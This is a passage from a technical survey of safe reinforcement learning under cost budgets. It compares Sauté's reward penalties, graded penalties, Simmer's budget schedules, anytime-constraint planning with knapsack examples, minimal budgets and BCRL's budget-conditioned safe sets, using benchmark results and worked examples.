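| No limit | −60.85 | 18.15 / 19.14 / 19.36 | 2.89 | 16.18 / 52.00 / 55.08 |
| Lagrangian | −61.15 | 6.44 / 12.44 / 14.85 | 2.96 | 19.21 / 52.00 / 55.05 |
| Damped Lagrangian | −61.17 | 5.68 / 10.02 / 10.94 | 2.90 | 18.24 / 52.00 / 59.78 |
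| CPO | −60.88 | 9.95 / 11.69 / 13.18 | 2.93 | 17.92 / 52.00 / 58.04 |
| CVaR | −60.91 | 7.81 / 13.90 / 17.41 | 2.90 | 0.93 / 0.00 / 33.02 |
| Sauté | −61.35 | 4.51 / 8.78 / 9.12 | 2.77 | 0.19 / 0.00 / 0.00 |

On the reacher task, only Sauté kept 99 per cent of its costs within budget, and it lost about half a point of return. The paper's cost formula for this task probably lacks a scale factor. It assigns a cost of at least 75 to a single step in the marked region, yet the budget is 10 and the agent without a limit had an average cost of only 18.

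The Safety Gym results overstate Sauté's advantage. Sootla and colleagues set the budget to roughly the average cost of an agent with no limit, so the Lagrangian methods and CPO, which limit only average cost, had almost nothing to correct. Unsurprisingly, they still crossed the hazard in some episodes. Sootla and colleagues also tuned Sauté's settings for this task but left the Lagrangian method and CPO at their defaults.

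Even so, a few outliers broke the limit in the separate tests of the finished policies. Other outliers had poor returns, apparently because the policy put safety ahead of the task, and these pulled Sauté's average return down. The table suggests that failures during training were rare but severe. At most 1 per cent of the point robot's episodes had any cost, yet the mean cost was 0.19, so those episodes must have averaged at least 19, about the whole budget. Sauté's failures were not due to layouts that no policy could solve safely, because Sootla and colleagues had avoided these by fixing the hazards in place instead of scattering them at random, as Safety Gym usually does.

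### How large should the penalty be?

According to the theory, a larger n brings the agent closer to full safety. Sootla and colleagues tested this on the double pendulum by training Sauté with six values of n for 600 rounds each, again with a budget of 40.

| n | Mean return | Return, 5th to 95th percentile | Mean cost | Cost, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.87 | 61.47 to 86.67 | 37.56 | 39.68 |
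| 10 | 71.68 | 64.34 to 83.01 | 38.38 | 39.47 |
| 100 | 79.29 | 72.65 to 91.18 | 37.71 | 39.69 |
| 1,000 | 83.95 | 80.24 to 89.16 | 38.15 | 39.40 |
| 10,000 | 78.95 | 67.24 to 86.73 | 38.09 | 39.50 |
| 100,000 | 76.42 | 67.19 to 85.81 | 37.92 | 39.45 |

Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs. At 10,000 and 100,000, both these episodes and episodes with poor returns became more common. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems. Ordinary rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, and a network that has to predict both 0.5 and −100,000 will struggle to predict the 0.5 accurately. They also stress that the differences are small. The 95th percentile of cost is below 40 in every row, so the effect of n on safety appears only in the rarest episodes, which are the ones an almost-sure constraint is meant to address.

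In the n = 0 row, the agent faces no penalty for overspending but still loses all further reward. When rewards are positive, that loss gives it a reason to stay within the limit. Only the agent that kept its ordinary reward after overspending behaved as if it had no limit.

### Penalties that grow with the overspend

Sauté's penalty does not depend on how far the agent is over budget. An agent that goes over by 1 and an agent that goes over by 100 at the same step receive the same reward from then on. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, proposed a graded penalty instead. Their agent observes its accumulated cost, which carries the same information as z when the budget is fixed and costs are not discounted. It keeps its ordinary reward throughout, and overspending changes the reward at step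 t as follows, where k is a penalty per unit of cost and C_t is the running total:

- while C_t ≤ B, the reward is r_t;
- at the step where the total first exceeds B, it is r_t − k C_t / γ_r^t;
- at every later step, it is r_t − k c_t / γ_r^t.

Dividing by γ_r^t cancels the discount, so a late overspend is penalized as much as an early one. Over a whole episode, the penalty is zero if C ≤ B and kC if C > B. With a budget of 10, a total of 11 gives a penalty of 11k and a total of 30 gives a penalty of 30k.

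This form allows Jiang and colleagues to prove the kind of bound for finite penalties that the Sauté paper lacks. Let V_free be the best value with no limit, and V_safe the best value when no episode may overspend. The best policy under the penalty scores at least V_safe, since the safe policy is available and incurs no penalty. It also scores at most V_free minus its average penalty. Its average penalty is therefore no more than V_free − V_safe. Each episode that overspends loses more than kB, which gives

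P(C > B) ≤ (V_free − V_safe) / (kB)

If V_free is 100, V_safe is 60 and B is 10, then the chance of overspending is at most 1 per cent with k = 400 and at most 0.1 per cent with k = 4,000. The bound reaches zero only when k is infinite, and then the problem is the same as Sauté's with an infinite n.

The same argument works for Sauté when rewards are non-negative and undiscounted and the penalty is immediate. Every overspending episode then loses at least n, so the chance of overspending is at most (V_free − V_safe)/n. In the double pendulum task, rewards are at most 1 over 200 steps, so V_free − V_safe can't exceed 200. The bound guarantees nothing at n = 200, and limiting the chance of overspending to 1 per cent could require n = 20,000, in the range where Sootla and colleagues found that training got worse. This is a worst case, since an agent that overspends early incurs the penalty many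 times. Still, the penalty needed for a proof can be larger than the penalty that trains well.

Jiang and colleagues also show that k = (V_free − V_safe)/φ guarantees the average limit E[C] ≤ B, where φ is B minus the largest average cost a policy can incur in episodes that stay within budget. If some policy has a cost of exactly B in every episode, φ is zero and no finite k satisfies the condition. The best policy in the two-step example does this, so the theorem gives no finite k even for that simple case.

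Two variants change what the penalty measures. If every overspending episode loses the same amount, the best policy is also optimal under some limit on the probability of overspending. If the loss is k(C − B), the best policy is also optimal under some limit on the average overspend, which Jiang and colleagues relate to CVaR. Both limits shrink to zero as k grows, but the designer can't set either one directly because it is hard to know beforehand what limit a given k produces.

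In practice, Jiang and colleagues start with a fairly large k and multiply it by 0.95 whenever all recent episodes have stayed under the limit, until it reaches a chosen floor. They tested this on an 8 × 8 grid where an agent must reach a goal and avoid pits. Each pit uses between 1 and 1.5 of the safety budget, the limit is 2 on average, and 5 per cent of moves are random. Averaged over five runs, both of their agents met the limit after 1,000 episodes. Of two earlier methods, one earned more reward but exceeded twice the limit, and the other was slower and also failed to meet the limit. Penalties of 1, 5 and 10 times a base value all worked, while a penalty of 0.001 had almost the same effect as none. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value and the floor may need tuning for each environment. They did not compare their agents with Sauté, so the experiments don't show whether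 a graded penalty works better than a flat one.

### Violations during training

Any penalty teaches the agent only after it has overspent. Sootla and colleagues state that Sauté does not address violations during training. This is a serious limitation when training on a real robot, though it matters little in a simulator.

Sootla and colleagues address this problem with Simmer, which raises the budget gradually during training. One benefit is a margin for error. If the real budget is 30 and the agent is training with 10, it can overspend by 20 without exceeding the real budget. They also suspect that a policy quickly learns to avoid the most dangerous actions under a strict budget and retains that knowledge as the budget grows.

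One version of Simmer uses a PI ("proportional-integral") controller. After training round k, it computes the error e_k, which is the scheduled budget minus the measured cost, and sets

B_(k+1) = B_k + K_p e_k + K_i × (sum of recent errors)

with a cap on the size of each change. For an almost-sure constraint, the measured cost is the highest of any episode in the round, and for an average limit it is the mean. On the pendulum, Sootla and colleagues set K_p to 0.01 and K_i to 0.005. If one round is 10 over schedule, and one ignores the smoothing that they also apply, the next budget drops by 0.15. They found that such small reactions worked best, because larger ones overreact to individual violations.

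The other version uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. Here, each state is a budget from a short list. When the measured cost is close to the current budget, keeping or raising the budget earns a reward of 1, and lowering it earns −1. This version needs a list of budgets but no schedule for moving between them.

Sootla and colleagues compared both versions with Sauté PPO on the pendulum task. Both substantially reduced the number of training episodes that went over budget. The PI version did better than Q-learning, though it also received more information from its schedule. Neither removed the burst of violations at the very start of training, when the agent doesn't yet know which actions are harmful and has to try some of them. Sootla and colleagues see no way to avoid this burst without further assumptions about the environment.

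Simmer mattered less under average limits. On the pendulum, a Lagrangian PPO agent that observed z had almost no violations of the average limit, with or without a changing budget, while the same algorithm without z had trouble converging. Sootla and colleagues used default settings for all of these agents and admit that tuning would help the version without z. They argue that an agent without z learns of a violation only after the episode, whereas an agent with z can observe at every step how close it is to one.

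They then tested Simmer on six harder Safety Gym tasks, again with average limits, raising the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Compared with the damped Lagrangian method alone, adding Simmer gave similar returns and generally lower costs, both at the end of training and throughout it. Returns on one task, PointPush1, were erratic, at about 15 in some runs and 5 in others. Simmer also needs more data, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies, one for each budget. Sootla and colleagues tested the two adaptive versions only on simple environments, so the evidence that these versions reduce violations of an almost-sure constraint comes mainly from a single pendulum.

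### Independent tests

Other researchers have since included Sauté in their comparisons, nearly always in its PPO version. They judge it by average cost, an easier test than the almost-sure constraint it was designed to satisfy. If its average cost exceeds the limit, it has also violated that constraint, but an average within the limit doesn't show that it satisfied the constraint.

Sauté's most favourable results come from five OmniSafe tasks in which a simulated robot must run without breaking a speed limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new Lagrangian method and uses Sauté as one of its baselines. With a budget of 25 and five runs per method, Sauté met the average limit on all five tasks.

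| Task | Sauté PPO: reward / cost | Lagrangian PPO: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,979 / 16.8 | 3,206 / 22.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,901 / 16.2 | 2,940 / 18.7 |
| Hopper | 1,651 / 17.9 | 962 / 14.0 |
| Swimmer | 36 / 3.4 | 65 / 28.0 |
| Walker2d | 2,411 / 18.9 | 2,982 / 13.5 |

Sauté's average cost also varied little between runs, by about 1 on Ant compared with almost 5 for the Lagrangian method. This fits the original claims that Sauté is reliably safe but earns somewhat less reward. However, the tasks suit Sauté because the cost depends directly on the robot's own speed, which the policy can observe and control.

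Sauté did much worse on *HASARD*, a set of six tasks in a first-person video game, each with three levels of difficulty, where the agent receives only camera images. Yu and colleagues, who used archived runs for the older methods, report that Sauté met the average limit in only 7 of 18 settings. Lagrangian PPO met it in only 3, but with one exception its misses were within 15 per cent of the limit, while Sauté's ranged from 24 per cent over to more than eight times the limit.

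Sauté sometimes far exceeded its cost limit and sometimes met it but earned little reward. On the easiest level of a task called Precipice Plunge, it earned 241 at a cost of 424, against a limit of 50. PPO with no limit earned 243 at a cost of 476, so the penalty had changed very little. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, Sauté stayed within its limit of 5 but earned 1.2, while P3O, another penalty method, earned 14.3 and also stayed within the limit. In all seven settings where Sauté met the limit, it earned less than P3O.

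The images may explain part of this, because Sauté's theorems assume that the agent observes the full state, and a single camera view doesn't show what is behind the agent or round the corner. But Sauté also struggled in a benchmark with full sensor readings. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe RL methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds, tuned its settings, and called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25.

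| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| Sauté PPO | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The figures give the share of tasks on which each method was safe, and Sauté's was the lowest of the seven safe RL methods. Tomilin and colleagues report that Sauté met the limit on a reaching task and on a walking task with hazards in the path, but otherwise behaved much like PPO with no limit. Lagrangian PPO was the safest but did not earn high rewards.

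These results contradict the impression from the 2022 experiments that adding the wrapper makes any algorithm safe. They don't refute the theorems, which concern infinite penalties and optimal policies. The most likely causes are details that the theorems leave to the designer. An agent would nearly ignore its limit if the penalty were too small for the task's rewards, or if the designer used an undiscounted budget as the discounted one without converting it. The flat penalty could also contribute, since an agent that has already overspent gains nothing by keeping further costs low.

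The choice of base algorithm is a less convincing excuse. Sootla and colleagues ran their harder tests with TRPO, while the benchmarks used PPO. But *HASARD* (2025) compared safe methods built on each algorithm and found that the PPO versions consistently did better on its easiest level.

The older results also call for caution because they come from few training runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error for a method's final score was about 40 per cent of the mean with three runs and 22 per cent with five. Sauté's original experiments used five runs per method, and Simmer's pendulum experiments with average limits used three. Neither Tomilin and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested Simmer, so its results still rest on the original experiments.

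## Anytime constraints: removing actions the agent cannot afford

Sauté's penalty discourages the agent from exceeding its safety budget but doesn't prevent it. McMahan and Zhu remove every action that might exceed the budget, so there is no penalty for the agent to weigh against reward or for the designer to tune. However, the resulting planning problem can be very hard to solve exactly.

### Building the list of affordable actions

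McMahan and Zhu consider tasks with a fixed number of steps T and finitely many states, actions and possible costs. Their agent tracks its total undiscounted cost so far, C, so z = B − C.

An action is affordable if the highest cost it could have, however unlikely, is no more than z. In an earlier example, an agent facing a penalty of 200 still took a shortcut that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding its budget. The affordability rule removes that shortcut, so the agent can only wait.

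The planner applies the rule as follows:

1. Start with a single pair, made up of the starting state and a total cost of zero.
2. For each pair (s, C), keep only the actions whose highest possible cost is at most B − C.
3. For each action that remains, combine every possible next state s′ with every possible new total C + c, and add these pairs to the list for the next step.
4. Repeat until the last step.
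5. Work backwards from the last step to find the best remaining action for each pair.

Step 5 is the ordinary Bellman equation with a shorter list of actions:

V*(s, z) = max over affordable actions a of ( r(s, a) + E[ V*(s′, z − c) ] )

The value is zero once the episode has ended. Before then, it is minus infinity for any pair with no action that stays within the budget. If the starting pair has a value of minus infinity, no policy can stay within the budget, and the algorithm reports this.

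Planners for Markov decision processes usually need only the backward pass. Here, the remaining budget could in principle be any number, so a forward pass keeps the problem finite by finding the totals that can actually occur. McMahan and Zhu prove that the resulting policy achieves as much reward as any policy that respects the anytime constraint, including policies that use the full history of the episode.

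They also prove that the agent never needs to act at random. If a policy that respects the constraint chooses randomly between two actions, both must be safe, so the agent can always take the better one. By contrast, random choice can be necessary under an expectation constraint, as in the two-step example.

With this construction, a designer can set a different budget for each step, such as an allowance that grows over the day, or check the total only at the end, which gives the almost-sure constraint for tasks with negative costs.

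Removing actions also requires more information than penalizing them. A Sauté agent discovers costs by incurring them, but a planner needs a list of the costs an action might have before it can remove that action. And because the rule ignores probabilities, even a very unlikely cost can rule out every action. If every road carries a tiny risk of an accident that costs more than the budget, the planner will report that the car cannot drive anywhere. The designer would then have to switch to a constraint that allows a small chance of exceeding the budget.

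When the probabilities are unknown, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn on the same pairs of state and total cost. The guarantee covers the final policy, but McMahan and Zhu leave open how an agent could learn such a policy without violations during training.

### A knapsack with three items

In the knapsack problem, the goal is to choose items that maximize total value while keeping total weight within a limit. As a decision process, it has a single state and one step per item, at which the agent either takes the item or skips it. Taking an item earns its value as reward and adds its weight as cost.

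Suppose the budget is 5 and there are three items, with costs of 2, 3 and 4 and rewards of 3, 4 and 5. The forward pass gives these totals:

| Item | Cost | Reward | Possible totals before | When the agent cannot take it | Possible totals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | never | 0, 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0, 2 | never | 0, 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0, 2, 3, 5 | after spending 2, 3 or 5 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

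The backward pass begins with item 3. The agent can take it only if it has used none of its budget, so a total of 0 is worth 5 at this point and every other total is worth 0.

At item 2, an agent that has used none of its budget should skip the item, because taking it earns 4 but leaves too little budget for item 3, which earns 5. An agent that has already used 2 units of budget should take item 2 and earn 4, because it has too little left for item 3 even if it skips item 2.

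Skipping item 1 earns at most 5, while taking it earns 3 now and 4 later. The best plan is therefore to take items 1 and 2, which uses the whole budget and earns 7. An agent that saved its budget for the most valuable item would earn 5.

### Why exact planning is hard

The knapsack is also why the general problem is hard. McMahan and Zhu prove that planning under an anytime constraint is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions, and costs and rewards that are fixed whole numbers. Nobody has found an algorithm for any NP-complete problem, a group that includes many scheduling and routing problems, whose running time is guaranteed to grow only as a power of the input size. Such an algorithm for one of these problems would give one for all of them.

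An expectation constraint avoids this difficulty because the agent can take an item in only a fraction of episodes. With a budget of 6 in the example, an agent with a limit on average cost can rank the items by reward per unit of cost. It always takes items 1 and 2, which cost 5, and takes item 3 in a quarter of episodes, for an average reward of 8.25. The strict agent can't exceed the budget in any episode, so its best choice is items 1 and 3, for a reward of 8. Following the ranking would not lead it to that combination.

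The strict problem is also sensitive to small changes in the budget. If the budget in the original example drops from 5 to 4.99, the best reward falls from 7 to 5, because items 1 and 2 no longer fit together. Under an expectation constraint, it would fall only to about 6.99. McMahan and Zhu point out that such jumps rule out linear programming, the standard method for expectation constraints.

With two budgets, even finding a safe policy can be hard. Suppose a machine must do three jobs that cause 3, 5 and 6 units of tool wear. It has two tools, each of which can take 7 units. The total wear and total capacity are both 14, but no division of the jobs keeps both tools within their limits. Deciding whether a safe split exists for a longer list of jobs is the partition problem, which is also NP-complete.

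With two budgets, any planner guaranteed to find a safe policy, even one with poor reward, would also solve the partition problem. McMahan and Zhu conclude that, unless P = NP, no useful approximation is possible in polynomial time by trading away a little reward, the usual approach when an exact answer takes too long.

The result does not cover a single budget. McMahan's later paper on deterministic policies gives a polynomial-time approximation for that case.

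### Costs with few digits

These results describe the worst case, and many practical problems are far from it. Planning time and the memory needed to store the policy both grow in proportion to the number of different totals the agent could have at any one step, which McMahan and Zhu call the cost diversity, D.

If the costs are whole numbers from 0 to 7 and an episode has 100 steps, the total is a whole number from 0 to 700, so D is at most 701. The number of possible cost sequences is far larger, but the agent needs only the total. If the costs instead have many decimal places, nearly every combination gives a different total. Fifteen items can then give 2^15, or 32,768, different totals, and each further item can double that number.

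In general, if every cost fits in b binary digits, then

D ≤ T × 2^(b+1)

for a single budget. The planning time is exponential in the number of digits but not in the length of the episode. For costs that need only a few digits, the exact method is therefore practical.

McMahan and Zhu note that computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so in practice their algorithm takes polynomial time. This is true but not very helpful, because with 64 binary digits the factor 2^(b+1) is about 37 billion billion. They acknowledge that the method can require a prohibitive amount of computation when costs need many digits. A designer who can count cost in coarse units, such as whole litres of fuel or number of collisions, avoids this problem.

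### Rounding costs down

When the costs need many digits, the planner can round them. McMahan and Zhu choose a unit ℓ and round each cost down to a multiple of it before adding it to the total. Each step's error is less than ℓ, so after T steps the true total is at most Tℓ above the tracked one. To limit the overspend to ε, the planner sets ℓ = ε/T.

Rounding down makes the planner optimistic. Every policy that respects the true budget also respects the rounded one, so the planner never rejects a safe policy, and the policy it chooses earns at least as much reward as the best safe one. But it may also accept policies that slightly exceed the true budget.

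Suppose the three items in the knapsack cost 2.4, 2.9 and 4.0, and the budget is still 5. No two items fit together, so the best safe plan is to take item 3 alone, for a reward of 5. With ℓ = 1, the costs round down to 2, 2 and 4. Items 1 and 2 now seem to cost 4 in total, so the planner takes both and earns 7, but their true cost of 5.3 exceeds the budget. With ℓ = 0.1, rounding changes nothing and the planner finds the best safe plan.

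If the budget must never be exceeded, the planner can use the same method with a budget of B − ε. An overspend of up to ε then stays within the real budget. McMahan and Zhu guarantee only that the reward is at least the best possible for the smaller budget, which can be much lower than the best possible for B. In the example, ℓ = 1 means ε = 3, so the planner works with a budget of 2, takes item 2 alone and earns 4. With ℓ = 0.1, the budget is 4.7 and the planner again finds the best safe plan.

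A planner with the smaller budget can never choose a plan that spends the real budget exactly. Rounding lowers a plan's total cost by less than ε, so a plan that costs B still appears to cost more than B − ε. In the original knapsack, this always excludes the best plan, which costs exactly 5. In the two-step example from the start, the real budget is 1 and the first step may cost 1 whatever the agent does, so with any smaller budget the planner reports that no safe policy exists. The exact method solves both examples easily because their costs are whole numbers, but they show that the repair can fail badly when a good plan needs the whole budget.

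The permitted overspend can also be a fraction of the budget. With ℓ = εB/T, the true total is at most (1 + ε)B, so ε = 0.1 allows an overspend of 10 per cent. If costs are never negative, there are then only about T/ε different totals. If the task never ends and costs are discounted, the planner can cut off the episode once later costs can add at most ε in total.

Negative costs, or refunds, can take the total far below zero, which leaves room for very large costs later, so the planner may have to track a very wide range of totals. McMahan and Zhu prove that approximation is hard unless the size of a single cost is bounded. This condition is mild for the car, since it can't burn more fuel on one stretch of road than its tank holds.

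### How long planning takes

McMahan and Zhu timed their methods on knapsack problems, with each item's cost and reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. They report the slowest of ten runs for the rounded method.

| Method | Steps | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 15 | 15 | about a minute |
| Rounded, overspend up to 10 per cent | 100 | 100 | about 2 seconds |
| Rounded, overspend up to 100 per cent | up to 100 | 100 | at most 0.0008 seconds |

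The first two rows differ as the theory predicts. The exact method has to track up to 32,768 totals at 15 steps and would be infeasible at 100 steps. The rounded method tracks at most about 1,000 totals at 100 steps.

However, these timings don't show how good the plans are. No item costs more than 1 and the budget equals the number of steps, so the best plan is simply to take every item. McMahan and Zhu chose such large budgets deliberately, to make the number of totals as high as possible. The fastest result comes from a run with 100 steps and a permitted overspend of 100 per cent. These settings make the unit ℓ equal to 1, so every cost rounds down to zero, and the planner is fast because it ignores cost.

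A separate test used budgets of 0.1 and 10 with between 10 and 50 steps. The exact method was too slow for most of these problems, so McMahan and Zhu compared the rounded method with its repaired version. The best safe reward lies between the rewards these two earn, with the repaired version at or below it and the rounded method at or above it. The two rewards were close even in the run where they differed most, so both must be close to the best safe reward. This is better evidence, especially for a budget of 10 and 50 steps, because taking every item would use about 25, well over the budget. On problems with up to 14 steps, where the exact answer was available, the repaired version matched it in nearly every trial.

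All these tests had a single state and costs known in advance, so they don't show how the method performs when the state changes or the costs are random. In a task like controlling a robot arm, a neural network would have to replace the table of pairs.

### Is the remaining budget enough to finish?

The affordability rule checks only the cost of the next action. Suppose a robot with 5 units of budget left can reach its goal by a road that costs 5 or through a tunnel that costs 2 to enter and 4 to leave. The rule lets the robot enter the tunnel, since 2 is less than 5, but it then has only 3 units left, which is not enough to leave.

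McMahan and Zhu's planner avoids this trap because its backward pass gives the pair "in the tunnel with 3 left" a value of minus infinity. They also show that such dead ends cannot occur if every state has an action that uses none of the budget. But an agent without a complete plan needs another way to recognise dead ends.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, provide one. They study the minimal budget, which is the smallest remaining budget that lets the agent act safely from a given state, and prove that it is the smallest solution of an equation much like Bellman's. Without discounting, and with z_min(s) for the minimal budget, the equation can be written as

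z_min(s) = min over actions a of max over possible outcomes (c, s′) of ( c + z_min(s′) )

Each action requires enough budget to cover its worst possible outcome, and the minimal budget at a state is the smallest requirement among the available actions. In the example, the minimal budget is 4 inside the tunnel and 0 at the goal. At the junction, the tunnel requires 2 + 4 = 6 and the road requires 5, so the minimal budget is 5. An action is safe in the long run if c + z_min(s′) is at most z for every possible next state s′, where c is the budget the action uses, z_min(s′) is the minimal budget at s′, and z is the remaining budget. With 5 units left at the junction, the robot must take the road.

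The equation can have several solutions, and the correct one is the smallest. If a robot can wait forever in some state without using any of its safety budget, the equation for that state reduces to z_min = z_min. The values 0, 5 and 100 all satisfy this, but the correct value is 0.

Castellano and colleagues' agent can also learn the minimal budget from experience. They suggest using this budget to narrow the search for a good policy. For example, a robot that will never enter the tunnel with fewer than 4 units doesn't need to learn what to do after entering with so few.

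McMahan and Zhu point out, however, that Castellano and colleagues consider only steps that use 0 or 1 unit of budget, and that finding minimal budgets need not lead to an efficient solution in general. In the knapsack problem, for example, the agent can always skip an item without using any budget, so the minimal budget is zero everywhere. It is trivial to compute but doesn't help the agent decide which items to take.

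The worst case can also make the minimal budget very large. In the variant of the two-step example where the first step costs 50 with probability 1/100, the minimal budget at the start is 50, even though that step costs 0.5 on average.

### Safe sets based on expected cost

In their BCRL method for learning from recorded data, Brahmanage and Kumar replace the worst case with an average. Let Q_c(s, a) be the lowest expected total cost that the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s, if it then does everything possible to keep costs low. The agent may take the action only if

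Q_c(s, a) ≤ z

The actions that pass this test form the budget-conditioned safe set. The smallest z for which this set contains any action is V_c(s), the lowest Q_c value in state s.

Q_c has the advantage of not depending on the reward or on the policy the agent is learning. In Lagrangian training, the policy, its estimated cost and the multiplier all change together, which can make learning unstable. Brahmanage and Kumar can estimate Q_c with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that minimises cost, and use the same estimates for every budget. An average is also much easier to estimate from a fixed set of records than a worst case, which may not appear in the records.

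When nothing is random, the method works with the update rule that Sauté uses, z′ = (z − c)/γ_s. The cost of an action and everything after it is then

Q_c(s, a) = c + γ_s V_c(s′)

If Q_c(s, a) is at most z, then V_c(s′) is at most (z − c)/γ_s, which is z′. So the next state always has at least one safe action, and the agent can't walk into a dead end like the tunnel. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that for deterministic tasks and policies, choosing only from the safe set is equivalent to keeping the total cost within the budget.

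### Why subtracting realised costs fails

With random transitions, Q_c(s, a) includes only the average of V_c(s′) over the possible next states, and the actual next state may be much worse than average.

Suppose a robot has z = 5 and there is no discounting. An action costs 1 and moves the robot to open ground or rubble with equal probability. From open ground, it can finish at no further cost. From rubble, the minimum further cost is 8. The expected total cost is 1 + (0 + 8)/2 = 5, so the action is in the safe set.

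If the robot subtracts the units the action uses, it has 4 left in both places. In the rubble, no action passes the test, and even the route that uses the fewest units brings the total to 9. On open ground, the robot can still use the remaining 4 units and pass the test, for a total of 5. If it does, the average total is 7, so the policy breaks its average limit of 5 even though the first action passed the test.

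Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity when outcomes are random. Their update, which they call soft budget-tracking, is

z′ = V_c(s′) + ( z − Q_c(s, a) ) / γ_s

The slack, z − Q_c(s, a), is how much cost the agent could still incur beyond the lowest expected cost. The update sets the new budget z′ to the lowest expected cost from the next state, plus the slack. In the example, the slack is zero, so z′ is 0 on open ground and 8 in the rubble. The robot now has to finish at the lowest expected cost in both places, and the average total is (1 + 9)/2 = 5.

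Slack shrinks only when the agent chooses an action that doesn't have the lowest expected cost. Good or bad luck doesn't change it. If nothing is random and the estimates are exact, the formula reduces to the ordinary update.

The same idea sets the starting value. If an episode can begin in different states, the harder ones receive a larger budget:

z_0 = V_c(s_0) + B − E[ V_c(s_0) ]

If B = 10 and the agent is equally likely to start in either of two states, whose lowest expected costs are 2 and 6, it starts with a budget of 8 in the first state and 12 in the second.

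Brahmanage and Kumar prove that if B is at least the lowest expected cost any policy could achieve, an agent that follows these rules always has at least one safe action, and its expected total cost is at most B. The guarantee covers only expected cost. In the example, the agent meets its constraint even though every episode that passes through the rubble ends with a total cost of 9 against a budget of 5.

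The agent therefore no longer observes its remaining budget in the ordinary sense. In the rubble, it has spent 1 of its 5 units, so 4 remain, but it observes an allowance of 8. This update is unsuitable for a designer who wants a limit on each episode.

### When the adjusted update is too strict

In deterministic tasks, every deterministic policy that meets the limit chooses only from the safe set. Brahmanage and Kumar can't guarantee this when outcomes are random, so their rules may then be stricter than the expectation constraint.

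The two-step example shows how large the loss can be. The first step costs 0.5 on average, so with a budget of 1 the slack is 0.5. The update gives the agent z = 0.5 at the second step, whether the first step cost 0 or 1. The shortcut costs 1, so the agent always waits and earns nothing. Under the expectation constraint, the agent could decide by coin toss and earn 5 on average. Subtracting the first step's actual cost from the budget would earn the same average without ever exceeding the budget.

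Subtraction works in the two-step example because the agent has enough budget for the worst case. It fails for the robot that may land in the rubble because the robot's budget is too small for the worst case.

Brahmanage and Kumar tested how much reward their rules lose on a grid where the agent sometimes moves in an unintended direction. The grid was small enough to calculate the best policy under the expectation constraint. Their method met the cost limit at every level of randomness where the limit could be met. It earned slightly less than the best policy and matched it as the randomness disappeared. So the loss in the two-step example is not typical of this grid, but one small environment can't show how often larger losses occur.

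### Results on benchmarks and at sea

On the 38 simulated tasks reported earlier, BCRL kept its average cost within the limit on every task, and on 16 of them it earned the highest reward of any method that did so. These results use the adjusted update for SafetyGym and BulletGym, whose tasks have random outcomes, and simple subtraction for the MetaDrive driving tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar also report results for both updates on all three groups. Costs are fractions of the budget.

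| Tasks | Simple subtraction: reward / cost | Adjusted update: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym, 21 tasks | 0.36 / 0.65 | 0.38 / 0.57 |
| BulletGym, 8 tasks | 0.52 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.67 |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.52 |

Simple subtraction also met the average limit on all 38 tasks, so the failure that is possible in theory did not appear in these results. In the two groups with random outcomes, simple subtraction had somewhat higher costs than the adjusted update, which at least matches the direction of the theoretical prediction.

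In the MetaDrive row, the adjusted update earned almost a third less reward than simple subtraction. This is unexpected because Brahmanage and Kumar describe these tasks as deterministic, and the two updates are identical in a deterministic task with exact estimates. Errors in the learned estimates are a likely cause, since the adjusted update depends on V_c and Q_c at every step, while simple subtraction needs only the recorded cost. The adjusted update's 0.48 is still higher than the 0.42 of the next best safe method, so the choice of update did not change BCRL's rank.

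In theory, the agent cannot choose an action outside the safe set, but Brahmanage and Kumar's version for recorded data does not block such actions when the policy runs. Instead, they train the policy only on examples where the budget is large enough for the recorded action, and rely on the learning algorithm to keep it close to those examples. They found that this worked without any extra penalty, but the trained network only tends to stay within the safe set, whereas McMahan and Zhu's method enforces a hard rule.

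The safe set excludes few actions while the budget is large. Brahmanage and Kumar measured the share of recorded actions that pass the test at different budgets. With at least 15 units left, nearly all actions pass in most environments. With 5 units left, 99 per cent pass in two of the tasks and 65 per cent in a third. They take this as evidence that the test is not too conservative. It also means that the policy is almost free to pursue reward until the budget is nearly used up.

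The method seems to work even when the cost estimates are less accurate. When Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training the estimates early, at 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the usual number of steps, violations increased only slightly.

In the Singapore Strait task, a ship incurs a cost of 1 whenever it comes within 555 metres of another vessel. Brahmanage and Kumar trained on about two years of recorded tracks from tankers and cargo ships. They tested each method in the most congested fifth of the recorded situations, with three training runs and 100 test voyages per run. Besides having a higher completion rate, BCRL steered more realistically, averaging 52 metres from the human captain's track, compared with 87 for CAPS and more than 250 for the other two methods.

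BCRL spent 4 percentage points less of its time in close encounters than the human captains did, which is only slightly more than the 3-point spread between training runs. The average could also be this low even if some voyages had far more close encounters than others. In the simulator, the other ships repeat their recorded tracks, so they don't give way to the agent or react if it comes too close, as a real crew might.

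## When the agent spends its budget

An agent can check that an action fits within its remaining safety budget, but that doesn't determine whether it should take the action. If a robot uses its last unit of budget on a shortcut now, it can't take a better one later.

### The shadow price

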